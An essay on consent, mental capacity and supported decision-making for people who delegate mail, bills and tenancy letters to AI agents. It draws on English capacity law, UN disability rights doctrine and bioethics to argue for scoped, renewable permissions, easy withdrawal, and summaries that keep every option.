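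A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand, but a user who sets up an agent in January can't know that the tax office will query a return in June or that the landlord will propose a new lease. They can still know which kinds of action the agent may take, how much it may spend, what harm a serious mistake could do and how they would hear about one. Agreeing to "bills under £200 from companies I have paid before" gives the user a fair idea of what will happen, which agreeing to "deal with my post" does not.

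Workman and colleagues (2000) point out in *Clinical and Ethical Implications of Impaired Executive Control Functions for Patient Autonomy* that understanding means not only knowing the facts but also weighing risks and benefits against one's own values and goals. A user might be glad to have an agent open electricity bills but hate the idea of it opening letters from a hospital or an estranged daughter. A single request for access to the whole inbox won't reveal that difference.

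Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person has capacity to make a particular decision if, at the time it must be made, they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. Someone who meets this test on Monday can give valid consent, and forgetting the details or losing track of the work by Thursday does not undo it.

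A diagnosis doesn't settle whether someone can consent, because people can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. Paul (2024), in *Dementia Research*, gives the example of a person with dementia who can't agree to complex surgery but can decide to have a flu jab. Judges also assess capacity decision by decision. 39 Essex Chambers' *A, B & C v X, Y & Z* (2012) summarises a case in which Mr Justice Hedley had to consider separately whether an elderly man could marry, make a will, grant or revoke a power of attorney, manage his affairs and take part in litigation. So a user might well have the capacity to let an agent pay the phone bill but not to let it choose an insurance plan. Many ethicists also want stronger evidence of capacity when the stakes are higher.

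A person can understand a decision and still not make it voluntarily. Workman and colleagues describe patients with executive dysfunction who understand their situation but have little control over how they respond to cues in front of them. A clinician can lead such a patient into "accepting" a care plan, and the acceptance will look like competent agreement. A set-up screen with one bright button marked "Allow all" is the same kind of cue. The paper draws on clinical experience and two case histories of men in their seventies in a psychiatric unit, so it is weak evidence about a 30-year-old with ADHD, but many people with no impairment also press the bright button.

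To withdraw consent, the user has to remember that the permission exists, decide to act, find the right settings page and get through several screens, quite possibly with a forgotten password. These are the kinds of steps that people with impaired executive function struggle with when paying bills. A user who dislikes the arrangement may leave it running for a year for the same reason they used to leave bills unpaid, so not cancelling is weak evidence that they still agree.

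### Deciding on a task without being able to do it

In 1988 the ethicist Bart Collopy set out six distinctions that people were overlooking in debates about autonomy in long-term care. One is between decisional autonomy, the ability to choose for oneself, and executional autonomy, the ability to carry out those choices. Another is between acting directly and delegating, which can itself be a way of staying in charge.

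In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Maitland (2012) applies Collopy's ideas to frail older people such as Mrs White, a widow of 83 who intends to stay in her flat for the rest of her life and needs 15 hours of help a week to do so. Mrs White can consent to having her shopping carried upstairs even though she can't carry it herself. Someone who has trouble getting started on a task can consent to help in the same way, although their difficulty is less visible than a weak hip.

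Doctors treating chronic illness often see patients agree to a treatment and then not follow it. Naik and colleagues argued that decisional autonomy alone can't explain this, and proposed adding "executive autonomy", the capacity to plan, sequence and carry out the tasks that a treatment involves. *Autonomy and Chronic Illness* (Scanlan and Kerridge, 2009) was a response to their argument. According to Arrieta Valero, people in developed countries follow long-term treatment only about 50% of the time on average, and in Spain an estimated 85% of patients with mild to moderate psoriasis don't follow theirs properly. The reasons vary and include confusing instructions and unpleasant creams. Still, if failing to do what one had agreed to do proved incapacity, a large share of people with chronic illnesses would lose the right to make medical decisions.

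English law reached a similar conclusion about money in *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988). An official had refused to register a power of attorney because the woman who granted it couldn't manage her own property and affairs when she signed. The judge allowed the appeal because she was able to understand the nature and effect of granting the power, with an explanation if necessary, and that was all the capacity she needed.

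The same reasoning applies to an agent. Delegating a task means deciding who does it, within what limits and at what risk. A person can understand all of that while being unable to do the task. They often understand their inability best of all, because they have dealt with late fees for years. They can also choose when to make the decision. Household affairs need constant attention, and urgent demands arrive on bad days as well as good ones, but granting a permission is a single act that can wait for a good morning.

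Scanlan and Kerridge agree that bioethics has concentrated on the cognitive side of competence, but they think the two-part model still puts too much weight on rationality and that autonomy has many components. Arrieta Valero argues that damage to one kind of autonomy generally affects the others. Someone who hasn't opened a bill for three years may gradually stop having opinions about bills, so an agent that took over the whole job could weaken their ability to decide while making up for their inability to act.

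*Informed Consent and Neuroanatomic Correlates of Intentionality and Voluntariness Among Psychiatric Patients* poses a more direct challenge, because it treats carrying out, monitoring and adjusting a care plan as things a patient should be able to do. Applied strictly, this would mean that people who can't monitor an agent couldn't consent to using one. That seems too strict, because very few people closely monitor their pension fund or their accountant either. However, somebody still has to notice when the plan stops working, even if an agent does the rest. Users who can't supervise their payments can still validly hand them over, as long as the arrangement doesn't rely on them to supervise it.

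### When a good interview is poor evidence

The argument so far assumes we can tell whether someone understands what they are agreeing to, usually by asking them. In a 2018 paper on the frontal lobe paradox, Melanie George and Sam Gilbert argued that asking fails badly for some people with brain injuries. The paradox is another name for the knowing-doing dissociation seen in EVR, the accountant.

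Besides the structure that an assessment provides, *Frontal lobe paradox*, by George and Gilbert in The Conversation, describes a loss of insight. A brain injury may damage the areas people use to monitor themselves, so that they sincerely deny needing help. The article describes a woman who persuaded a series of professionals that she could live alone after her injury. She couldn't make meals or remember her lifesaving medication, and she died at home shortly afterwards.

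Professionals in England have tried to adapt capacity assessments to cases like hers. The test in the Mental Capacity Act is whether a person can decide at the "material time". Cameron and Codling, in *When mental capacity assessments must delve beneath what people say*, argue that this can include the time when the person has to carry out the decision, as well as the interview. Procedures Online's *Executive function and mental capacity practice considerations* (2025) says that someone who weighs facts well in an interview but doesn't apply them in everyday life may lack capacity under the "use or weigh" part of the test. It adds that repeated unwise decisions could be evidence of executive dysfunction.

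The courts have looked at capacity for particular decisions, and have not treated doubts about executive function in one area as proof of incapacity in every area. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Executive capacity and the Court of Protection* reports the case of Y, an autistic woman in her early twenties with brain injuries from a road accident. She could decide about taking cross-sex hormones and using the internet without a judge's ruling, but in 2023 Mr Justice Hayden had to determine whether she had the capacity to make decisions about her care and where she lived.

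This approach would go wrong if assessors applied it loosely. Almost every adult with ADHD has said they would pay something on Friday and then not paid it, and that can't be enough to take away their right to decide. Assessors should consider whether the person knows that they often don't do what they intend. Someone who says "I won't open these, I never do, so please take them" has used the relevant information about as well as anyone could. But if someone has never opened one of the agent's reports and sincerely says "I'll check it every Sunday", their decision rests on a false belief about what will happen.

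The frontal lobe paradox affects consent to an agent mostly through promises about future behaviour. A user may explain very well what the agent does and what could go wrong, and then promise to keep watch over it. An assessor or company that relies on this promise makes the same mistake the professionals made with the woman in George and Gilbert's example. It would be better to see what the user does. The agent could put a small test question in a real report in the first week, and if the user doesn't answer it, that is some evidence that their oversight won't work.

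This is a serious worry for a minority of unknown size. Newstead and colleagues traced three of the four news articles that named the paradox back to George and Gilbert's 2018 paper. They accept that standard tests miss many deficits, but warn against changing law and policy on such narrow evidence. People with poor insight are unlikely to sign up for an agent themselves, since they don't think they need one. A worried relative will usually set it up for them, so it is important to ask who has consented.

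Workman and colleagues describe a patient whose case would probably look different with an agent. Mr A, aged 74, scored 28 out of 30 on a standard test of mental state but never began an activity on his own, although he took part properly once somebody else had started it. He strongly opposed moving to a nursing home but proposed no alternative, and staff eventually moved him there without incident. Workman and colleagues think this was right, because respecting a refusal assumes that the patient can carry out some other plan, and Mr A couldn't.

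This argument depends on what help is available. If an agent and a few hours of home care could have carried out another plan, Mr A's lack of one would have been a much weaker reason to override him. He also had delusions, since treated, and a history of dangerous neglect, so such help might not have changed the outcome. Still, as tools for carrying out decisions improve, we should be slower to override the people who make them.

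### Can a good day bind a bad one?

Capacity and motivation both go up and down. Paul notes that the capacity of people with dementia varies with time, mood, trust and the task, while the people who must approve a decision need a yes or a no. For research studies, she advises assessing people at the time of day that suits them best, with a relevant task. The same would be sensible when setting up an agent, but it doesn't settle what should happen if the user says one thing on a good day and the opposite on a bad one.

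Medicine has two models for this kind of consent. An advance directive records the treatment a person wants if they later become unable to decide, or names someone to decide for them. A Ulysses agreement asks others to override the person's later objections. It is named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask a clinic to treat them during their next manic episode even if they refuse at the time. An agent's user could make a milder version, such as "If I try to cancel the rent payment, make me wait a day."

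The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) discusses why a person's earlier wishes should override their current ones. We could ask what would make the rest of the person's life as pleasant as possible, or what would make their life better as a whole. The answers can conflict, as when a man who never wanted to burden his family develops dementia and now wants care that would burden them heavily. One reason to follow his earlier wish is that he made it when he could reflect on his whole life. But he has to live with the decision now that he has dementia, and he may no longer care about what he used to value.

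That conflict is rarer with bills. A woman with depression still wants her rent paid in November, as she did in May, but she can't get it done, so the agent isn't overruling her when it pays. The hard cases are those in which the person objects on a bad day.

One objection to holding the user to the earlier instruction is that they may have learned something new since giving it. For example, they may be cancelling the rent payment because they have moved out. The agent can handle most of these cases by waiting briefly and asking what has changed, but a rule that made no exceptions for new facts would do real harm.

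It is also unclear who would decide that the user is having a bad day. If the agent decides, based on late-night typing or a burst of spending, then software is assessing its user's capacity. Researchers have found that physicians judging capacity in patients with dementia agree little more often than chance would predict, so we shouldn't expect much from an inference based on typing. Users can avoid the problem by tying the restraint to an action and a time limit. For example, a one-day wait before the agent cancels a rent payment can apply every day, so nobody has to judge the user's condition.

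A self-binding agreement also gives companies a respectable excuse for making it hard to leave, which they would like for commercial reasons. The restraint should therefore protect a payment the user depends on, such as rent or electricity, and never the subscription to the agent. The user should also actively choose the restraint, because if the company switches the delay on by default, the user hasn't made a promise to themselves.

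The most basic limit on an instruction given on a good day is legal. People with ADHD very rarely lose mental capacity on a bad day, and adults with capacity may change their minds, even unwisely. Under English law, a person can revoke even a lasting power of attorney, which is designed to survive a loss of capacity, as long as they still have the capacity to do so. An agent can reasonably follow a good-day instruction to slow the user down and make them confirm, but not to ignore them when they have waited, understood and still said no.

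People may need help writing such instructions. Research on psychiatric advance directives found that working with a facilitator made people with cognitive impairments more competent to write the directives. Nobody appears to have tested whether similar help works for instructions to an AI agent.

### A crisis, a decline and an impulse

Suppose a man with depression has sixty unopened envelopes and a letter threatening to send bailiffs. At one in the morning he installs an agent, grants it every permission and tells it to make the letters stop.

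The man with the envelopes probably has legal capacity, since he understands that software will handle his post. But a person can pass that test and still not be choosing freely. *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (Smith, Smolenski and colleagues, 2024) discusses the argument that people who have just survived an opioid overdose may meet the usual criteria for capacity and still refuse care in a way that isn't autonomous. His situation is much less extreme, but he is choosing relief and has thought very little about access to his savings. His instruction to make the letters stop is also ambiguous. The agent could follow it by settling the debts or, disastrously, by hiding the letters from him.

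Refusing to help until he feels better would leave him facing the bailiffs. An agent could instead do what is urgent and easy to reverse: sort the envelopes from photographs, find the dates that matter, and draft a request for more time. This emergency permission might last two weeks and exclude payments above a small sum. *Informed Consent and Neuroanatomic Correlates* recommends finding out, often through the family, how a patient feels about treatment when the patient is not acutely ill. The man can answer for himself during the day a week later, and his answer should decide whether the agent gets a standing permission.

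The second problem develops gradually. A woman of 71 carefully sets up an agent with sensible limits that she fully understands. Three years later she has moderate Alzheimer's disease and no longer knows what the agent is, but it is still paying her bills.

At common law, an ordinary power of attorney ended when the person who granted it lost capacity. Legislators created enduring and then lasting powers so that a chosen person could keep acting after that point, and the Mental Capacity Act sets formal requirements for making one. A permission in an app has none of these safeguards, but it continues after the user loses capacity because nothing switches it off. The agent may also remove a warning sign. In the American credit records that Nicholas and colleagues studied, missed payments started to rise years before a dementia diagnosis. If software had been paying those people's bills, the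 missed payments would not have appeared.

Her contentment matters to some degree. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report June 2026* (2026) describes a Supreme Court ruling that people who lack the capacity to decide about their care and residence can still give "subjective consent" to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty. The ruling replaced the court's own 2014 test. It concerns liberty under human rights law and gives nobody authority to spend money, so it doesn't make the app permission valid. But it suggests that a person's acceptance of an arrangement can matter legally after they lose the capacity to decide on it.

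Stopping the electricity payments to respect her autonomy would be cruel. The agent's permission should shrink to essential bills while a person with proper authority takes over. Paul similarly argues that the role of human supporters must be re-evaluated regularly as dementia progresses.

Suppose a user with ADHD gets fed up with notifications at eleven at night and cancels everything the agent is doing. Her rent is due in the morning, and the agent is halfway through disputing a £300 charge. By next week she may feel regret or relief.

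She has the right to cancel, and irritation with software isn't a sign of incapacity. Maitland quotes Collopy's warning against too readily taking older people's "periodic lapses in function as proof of permanent incapacity", and it applies here too. The agent should stop at once. It can also show her, on one screen, the two things she has left unfinished and ask whether she wants either to go ahead. If she had earlier chosen a one-day hold on cancelling the rent, it should apply tonight, but she should still be able to override it by confirming again in the morning.

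Many users won't want such a hold. Very few of the veterans with money managers would wait even a day for their own money. People may feel differently about a hold that protects their rent, but take-up will probably be low. A less restrictive protection is to keep her settings, with her agreement, for a month or so after she cancels, so that she can restore them with one tap. Rebuilding the arrangement from nothing would be the kind of task she finds hardest.

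### Writing the permission

These cases suggest that set-up should take longer than most companies would like. The agent could start with a trial month in which it only reads, drafts and proposes. Workman and colleagues recommend a similar trial for Mr B, a 78-year-old who wanted to go home but had trouble managing money. His trial would be time-limited and closely monitored, and would stop if it went badly. During a trial month, users can see what the agent does with real letters, which is far more informative than a list of features. The month also shows whether they read the reports.

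Towards the end of the month, the user could explain the arrangement in their own words, including what the agent may spend and how to stop it. A supporter, a person the user has chosen to help with decisions, can sit with them. This tests the company's explanation as well as the user's understanding, so if the user gets it wrong, the company should try a clearer explanation before anyone doubts their capacity.

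The scope of consent should be set separately for each kind of task, because consent to one doesn't imply consent to another. The table gives an example for a user with ADHD who lives alone. Its limits and dates are illustrative, as no research has tested them.

| Task | What the user permits | Renewal | If the permission lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail | Reading everything except from senders the user excludes | Yearly | Stops after two reminders |
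| Paying regular bills | Named companies, with a cap for each | Every six months | Rent and utilities continue for 60 days; the rest stop |
| Writing letters | Drafts for the user to send, then routine replies | Every six months | Goes back to drafts |
| Emergency help | Sorting, finding deadlines, asking for more time | Ends after two weeks | Stops, unless the user sets up a standing permission |

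The user agrees at the start to 60 days of essential payments after the permission runs out, so the agent already has authority to make them. This period is included because people with impaired prospective memory are likely to forget to renew. A missed renewal is a reason to contact the user in another way and then, if they agreed to it beforehand, to contact their supporter. It can't be treated as a refusal or as proof of incapacity.

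How often permission should be renewed depends on how reliably each renewal detects a loss of capacity. Suppose the user loses capacity at a random point between renewals, which are *T* months apart, and each later renewal has a probability *p* of revealing the loss. On average, the permission stays in place for *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) months after it stops being valid. A careful yearly conversation that detects the problem 90% of the time leaves a gap of about seven months, while a quarterly pop-up that detects it 20% of the time leaves a gap of more than thirteen months. The model is crude, since a progressive illness becomes easier to spot, but it explains why frequent renewals are not enough if the user can get through them by pressing "Continue".

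In a better renewal, the user would see a few things the agent did, including a mistake, and be asked what they would like to change. For someone with stable ADHD, once a year is probably often enough. Someone with early dementia should have more frequent renewals from the start, and should be encouraged to make a lasting power of attorney while they still can. A change of circumstances, such as a new diagnosis, a bereavement or a house move, should bring the next renewal forward.

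Withdrawing consent has to be easier than any other step, because it is the one step the user can't rely on the agent to help with. Texting "stop" should be enough, without a password or a menu, and every report should remind the user of this. The user should also be able to stop one task and keep the others. Otherwise, someone annoyed by a badly written letter would have to put up with it or lose help with paying their rent.

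## Does the agent support decisions or make them?

Suppose a landlord writes to his tenant, Joan, offering a new one-year lease for an extra £60 a month. He adds that she could instead switch to a monthly tenancy for an extra £90 a month, or propose a different rent by the 15th. Joan had a stroke two years ago. She has no trouble understanding letters like this, but they sit on her table for weeks. Her agent reads this one and asks her, "Your rent is going up by £60. Shall I sign the renewal?" and she presses yes.

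The agent followed its permissions, which require it to ask before signing anything. But Joan never learned that she could have negotiated or rented month to month, so it is hard to say she chose the lease. Lawyers and philosophers of disability have argued for about twenty years over when helping someone decide becomes deciding for them, almost always with human helpers in mind.

### Helping someone decide and deciding for them

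*Supported Decision-Making in social care services for autistic people* (Hennessy, 2023) defines supported decision-making as helping someone make a decision for themselves, and substituted decision-making as making it for them. The clearest case of substitution is guardianship, in which a court gives someone else the power to decide for a person.

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others "in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to act on them, for example by signing a lease. States must give disabled people access to the support they may need to use this power, with safeguards to ensure that the support respects the person's "rights, will and preferences" and is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence.

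The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, reads the article strictly. In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), it told states to abolish substituted decision-making and said that offering support alongside it was not enough. On this reading, poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity. If nobody can work out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests. The committee has kept this position. Extracts collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025) show it criticising Finland for the large number of disabled people still under guardianship.

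Matthew Burch argues that we should reject the committee's demand. Largent and Peterson (2021), in *Supported Decision-Making in the United States and Abroad*, also think substitution is sometimes unavoidable and should be a last resort. They imagine Sam, whose brain injury has left him awake but unaware, so no amount of explanation or patience will help him decide anything. Another hypothetical patient, Jane, is a retired attorney with mild cognitive impairment who can decide with her spouse's help now but probably won't be able to in late dementia.

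For someone like Sam, the committee would follow the best interpretation of his will. Somebody still has to interpret it and sign the form, so this looks like substitution under a different rule. The rule can still change the decision. A guardian who follows best interests might stop a man's monthly gift to a donkey sanctuary because he can't really afford it, while one who follows his will would probably continue it. Stavert (2021), in *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts*, describes a continuing debate about whether equal rights require ending substitution.

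The critics seem right that some people need someone else to decide for them. But courts let others decide far more widely than those cases could justify. According to *Supported Decision making*, a report for American state courts, the limited evidence suggests that the vast majority of American guardianships cover every area of a person's life.

Most people who want an agent for their bills have mental capacity, so the argument about last resorts mostly doesn't apply to them. The committee's description of substitution is still useful, and it has three features: the system removes the person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker, and the decision-maker follows the person's supposed best interests. The 2014 text of *General comment No. 1* joined these with "and", but a 2018 correction changed it to "or", which suggests that any one of them is enough. The committee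 was describing legal regimes, not apps. By analogy, though, an agent that Joan installed herself, and that takes away none of her rights, would still have the third feature if it picked the lease it calculated to be best for her.

Some choices are still acceptable for an agent to make. Joan may not care which of two delivery slots she gets, and can happily leave that to the agent. The lease was a problem because she had not handed that choice over and didn't know the agent had made it.

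### Three steps for one person's mail

According to Largent and Peterson, people usually set up supported decision-making in three steps. They choose the areas of life in which the person needs and wants help, then the kinds of help, and then put both into a formal agreement with one or more supporters. A person can have the capacity to make such an agreement without having the capacity to make every decision it covers, as with granting a power of attorney.

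Joan could use the same steps for her post. She wants help with bills and with letters from her landlord and the benefits office, but not with letters from her family. She understands her electricity bill and only wants someone to deal with it, but a benefits form makes her anxious enough that she wants company while she fills it in. For the third step, she and her brother Alan write down who does what, and she copies the agent's part into its settings.

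| Letters from | The agent | Joan | Alan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and phone companies | Compares each bill with earlier ones and pays it within her limits | Sets the limits and deals with anything odd | Does nothing unless she asks |
| Landlord | Lists every option in the letter and drafts replies | Chooses, and decides whether to negotiate | Talks over changes to the tenancy |
| Benefits office | Finds the deadline, lists the papers needed and fills in the form from her answers | Gives the answers and checks them | Sits with her while she does it |
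| Hospital | Enters appointments in her calendar | Reads everything else | Comes along if she invites him |
| Family and friends | Leaves them unopened | Reads and answers them | Does nothing |

The second row would have prevented the problem with the lease, because Joan asked to see every option. Without an agreement, the agent would have to guess how much she wanted to know.

Joan's agreement should also separate her decisions from other people's. Hennessy gives the example of a man in supported housing who wants to install a pole and invite pole dancers. Some of that is up to him, some to the housing association and some to the dancers, and good support includes explaining which is which. Joan can decide to ask for a lower rent, but the landlord decides whether to accept it. An agent that summarised his proposal as "the rent is going up" would present his opening offer as a fact.

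### A false leg or an octopus's arm

In 2009 the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compared a good supporter to an artificial limb. A prosthetic leg does the work of a missing one, but the wearer decides where to walk. A supporter can likewise do part of a person's thinking without bringing in their own idea of what would be good. The aim is to get as close as possible to the decision the person would have reached alone. Silvers and Francis want the result "stripped of the personality of the trustee", meaning the supporter, in a passage quoted by McCarthy and Howard in *Supported Decision-Making*.

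McCarthy and Howard think this is the wrong aim. Hardly anyone makes important decisions alone, so it is odd to make disabled people's decisions imitate ones made alone. People also tend to choose a supporter because they trust that person's judgement and know that the person cares about them, and a prosthesis lacks these qualities. *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* similarly argues that if a friend asked us for help with a decision about a loan, we would do a poor job if we only handed over the relevant information.

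McCarthy and Howard prefer to compare the supporter to an octopus's arm, which explores and uses some discretion while the brain coordinates it. That discretion needs a limit, which they take from the political idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, someone dominates a person if they can redirect that person's decisions without regard to what the person cares about, even if they never do. O'Shea, in *A Civic Republican Analysis of Mental Capacity Law*, uses the same idea to criticise laws that give some people arbitrary power over others.

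McCarthy and Howard turn this into five conditions. The supporter must be able to justify the decision publicly in terms of the person's own outlook, which includes their attachments and dislikes as well as their considered values. The person must have had a chance to contest both the decision and the supporter's role in it, and must show no sign of objecting. They must also get regular chances to confirm the supporter, and can reject a supporter without giving a reason. Other people, such as a doctor or social worker, also get to know the person's outlook so that they can challenge a supporter whose account of it seems wrong.

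Both accounts began with people whose disabilities are very different from Joan's. McCarthy and Howard write about medical decisions for people with intellectual disabilities, some of whom barely speak. Joan can speak for herself, but she depends on her agent to tell her what decisions there are to make.

### Where the summary becomes the decision

When an agent summarises a letter for Joan, it makes a decision for her if it leaves out something that might have changed what she did. Omitting the option of a monthly tenancy may decide where she lives next year, whereas omitting the landlord's reference number decides nothing. An agent often can't tell which omissions would matter, so it should be free to cut background and repetition but should keep every option and deadline. Silvers and Francis would presumably agree, since a prosthesis for reading ought to pick up whatever Joan would have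 noticed herself.

The two accounts disagree about ranking, because a ranking needs a standard. Over a full year the lease adds £720 to Joan's rent and the monthly tenancy adds £1,080, so an agent that ranks by cost will put the lease first. But Joan may be thinking of moving nearer her daughter in four months. If she moves then, the monthly tenancy would add only £360, while the lease could leave her paying rent on an empty flat for eight months. The agent may not be able to know about the move if she has only talked about it on the phone.

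A strict prosthesis could rank the options only by Joan's own standard, so it would have to ask her for one or leave the list unranked. An agent built on McCarthy and Howard's account could also suggest cost as a standard, or point out that similar flats nearby are cheaper and she might haggle, as long as it showed her the standard and let her change it. This seems the better model for someone like Joan, who has difficulty getting started and could easily leave a neutral list of options in the pile on the table.

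The agent influences Joan most through the replies it drafts. If it has already written an acceptance, she can send it with one tap, but to haggle she would have to write a letter from scratch. Most people would be somewhat more inclined to accept as a result. Someone with an initiation deficit would be much more inclined to, because every alternative requires her to start a task, which is what she finds hardest. The agent can make the options equally easy by drafting a reply for each, including one that asks for more time, so that she can send any of them with one tap.

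To see how these effects combine, suppose (with invented numbers) that the summary includes Joan's preferred option 95% of the time, the agent ranks it first in 80% of those cases, and she always sends the top draft. She will send something other than what she would have chosen in 24% of cases (1 − 0.95 × 0.80). If she looks past the top option half the time, and picks her favourite whenever she does, this falls to 14.5%. More effort can't bring it below 5%, because she can't choose an option that isn't on the list. Leaving out options is therefore worse than ranking them badly, and harder for her to detect.

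A user's silence is weak evidence of agreement. McCarthy and Howard want supporters to actively draw out any objection, and an agent could do this by occasionally showing Joan a whole letter beside its summary and asking whether she would have wanted to know anything else. It could also give a reason for each ranking, such as "cheapest over a year, which you told me matters most". Joan can dispute the reason, and Alan can tell whether it sounds like her.

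### What studies have found

Evidence on supported decision-making is thin even where all the supporters are human. In *Supported Decision-Making*, Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013) found that despite much rhetoric about its advantages, little was known about how it worked in practice or what its outcomes were. Hennessy describes very positive results from a South Australian trial, completed in 2012, in which supporters formed close relationships with the people they helped. One supporter self-described as "a trusted friend, not a carer". The report for American state courts also mentions pilot studies with positive outcomes. But people who join a pilot may already have someone willing to help them, and the success of support depends largely on having such a person.

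*I Want to Be Interdependent* (Hyseni, Martinis and colleagues, 2026) reports on Americans with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder. Interviewers helped each participant work out where they wanted support, choose a main supporter and write a plan, then asked twice over the following months how it was going. The text lists 31 participants, but the tables list 34. Only 22 completed all four interviews, and the 12 who dropped out were worse off at the start. None of them was working, compared with 6 of the 22 who stayed.

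At the third interview, 91% of those who stayed in the study were satisfied or very satisfied with how they were using supported decision-making. By the fourth, this had fallen to 75%, and 15% were dissatisfied. Hyseni and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may explain the drop, since the interviews ran from mid-2019 to the end of 2020, but the novelty may also have worn off. The study had no comparison group, and supporters sat in on the interviews, which would discourage most people from complaining about them.

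The details are more useful for designing an agent than the satisfaction scores. Of those who answered, 57% wanted or needed help keeping a budget and 35% wanted or needed help paying rent and bills on time. Participants often valued encouragement and motivation as much as explanation, and some managed to act where they had previously struggled. Only one in five used support in all the areas they had planned. Most used it for whatever came up, including things that weren't in their plan. Joan's table of senders won't cover every letter either, so she needs a rule for letters that fit none of its rows, such as having the agent show her the whole letter.

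Almost all participants (95%) wanted a doctor to make the decision in an emergency, with their supporter there to help them ask questions and stay calm. Hyseni and colleagues note that wanting help with a decision is different from wanting someone else to make it, but they counted both as needing support. The 35% who wanted help with bills may therefore include people who would prefer someone else to handle their bills entirely.

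Adults without disabilities don't have to prove in a trial that they do better when they make their own decisions. Defenders of supported decision-making reasonably answer the complaint about evidence by saying that, under Article 12, disabled people shouldn't have to either. This is a reason to respect a person's right to decide, but it doesn't show that any particular way of helping them works. A company that advertises its agent as decision support should have to show that users end up with the choices they would have made if they had read the whole letter.

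Hidden influence is a more serious worry. A guardian decides openly, and a court can ask why. A supporter can bring about the same outcome by describing one option warmly and leaving out another, and the record will show the decision as the person's own. The UN committee accepts that people who rely on support may be at greater risk of undue influence, and lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation among the signs of such influence. A bully would show these signs, but a brother who honestly thinks the lease is best and mentions nothing else would not, and neither would the agent's message to Joan.

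One reply is that guardians can be just as biased and have more power. Another is that safeguards can help. The committee wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who isn't following the person's wishes, and the person to be able to end the arrangement at any time. Both protections are sensible, but they depend on somebody noticing the influence. An agent has an advantage here because it can keep the original letter next to its summary for anyone to compare, whereas a conversation between brother and sister leaves no record. Kohn has not rejected supported decision-making either. Kohn (2021) criticised American laws on it for giving disabled people few rights or none, but Simmons (2021), in *Reinforcing Autonomy and Displacing Guardianships with SDMs*, describes the article as a call to action with a plan for better laws.

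Formal agreements seem to suit people with dementia least. *Decision-Making Supports and Cognitive Decline* (Diller, 2025) explains that American statutes mostly provide for agreements in which trusted people help someone obtain information, process it and communicate a decision. Diller thinks support can preserve the autonomy of people with dementia, but that these agreements don't fully address cognitive decline. Older people also face resistance from courts and services. *Supported Decision-Making* (Whitlatch and Diller, 2022) attributes this partly to a habit of putting protection before autonomy and partly to assumptions about what a dementia diagnosis means.

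Diller proposes a planning process that starts from the person's values and combines supported decision-making with advance directives. If a woman with early Alzheimer's disease writes "I would rather stay in this flat than save money", that note may be more useful in three years than a list of which letters the agent can open. It could guide her supporters when she can no longer compare three kinds of tenancy but may still have clear feelings about the flat. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* describes a philosophical dispute over whether agency depends on decision-making skills, such as comparing tenancies, or on the capacity to value things, which can outlast those skills.

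An agent could store such a note and bring it up when the landlord writes. It shouldn't apply the note by itself once she can no longer correct it. Using a years-old note to work out what someone would have wanted is substituted decision-making, which should be done by a person with the authority to do it.

### Can software be a supporter?

W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026), an early draft from the web standards consortium, defines supported decision-making as "human or technological assistance" with a choice. The UN committee also counts some things other than people as support, such as bank information in a form customers can understand. So an agent can provide support, but it is less clear whether it can be a supporter whom Joan trusts to be on her side.

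Silvers and Francis want someone with no personal investment in the role, and in that respect software fits their ideal better than any brother could. An agent doesn't get hurt when Joan ignores its advice, hope to inherit her savings, or get tired of explaining the same form. But an agent without a personality can still have a slant. Its developers and its training affect which details it treats as important and what it counts as "best". Joan can't see any of this, whereas she has known Alan for 58 years and can allow for his hatred of landlords.

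The company that runs the agent may also have its own interests. Article 12 requires states to keep support free of conflicts of interest, which is also a good standard for anyone providing that support. A company that earned commission from energy suppliers would have a reason to rank those suppliers first. A company funded only by subscriptions would still have a reason to keep Joan dependent on its agent. A biased ranking rule would affect far more people than a biased brother could, pushing millions of users in the same direction, perhaps too slightly for any of them to notice. Companies could reduce the problem by refusing payment from anyone whose offers their agents rank and by letting outside auditors test the rankings.

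An agent may have read every email Joan has received in ten years and hold details of her tariff that she has forgotten, but it has much less information about what she says on the phone or how her voice changes when she talks about moving. Her records may also be misleading. Someone who has paid late fees for years might seem not to mind them, when in fact she hates them but couldn't get started on the bills. McCarthy and Howard require supporters to find out what the person thinks about the decision at hand, so an agent that inferred Joan's wishes from her past behaviour would fail their test, however accurate its inferences were on average.

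Not every user will have a supporter like Alan. Some of the people Hyseni and colleagues interviewed had no consistent supporter, and others had supporters who knew little about the matter at hand. One woman said that her mother and her roommate had "no clue about mental illness". Until they find better support, a well-designed agent that can explain a form at any hour may be much better than the help they have now. The committee says that states must help isolated people find support, and an agent doesn't discharge that duty.

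An agent is probably best described as a tool that does some of a supporter's work. It can find options, explain them and carry out the person's choice, but someone outside the company that built it needs to be able to check what it left out. A friend can do this, or an advice worker who looks over a few letters twice a year.

### How much should a human supporter see?

Alan can only notice that the agent left out the monthly tenancy if he sees the letter. But if he sees all of Joan's letters, she loses privacy that she would have kept by managing her own post. The UN committee tells states to ensure that supporters respect privacy, and W3C gives the example of someone who might want help with grocery shopping without the helper finding out that they buy cigarettes.

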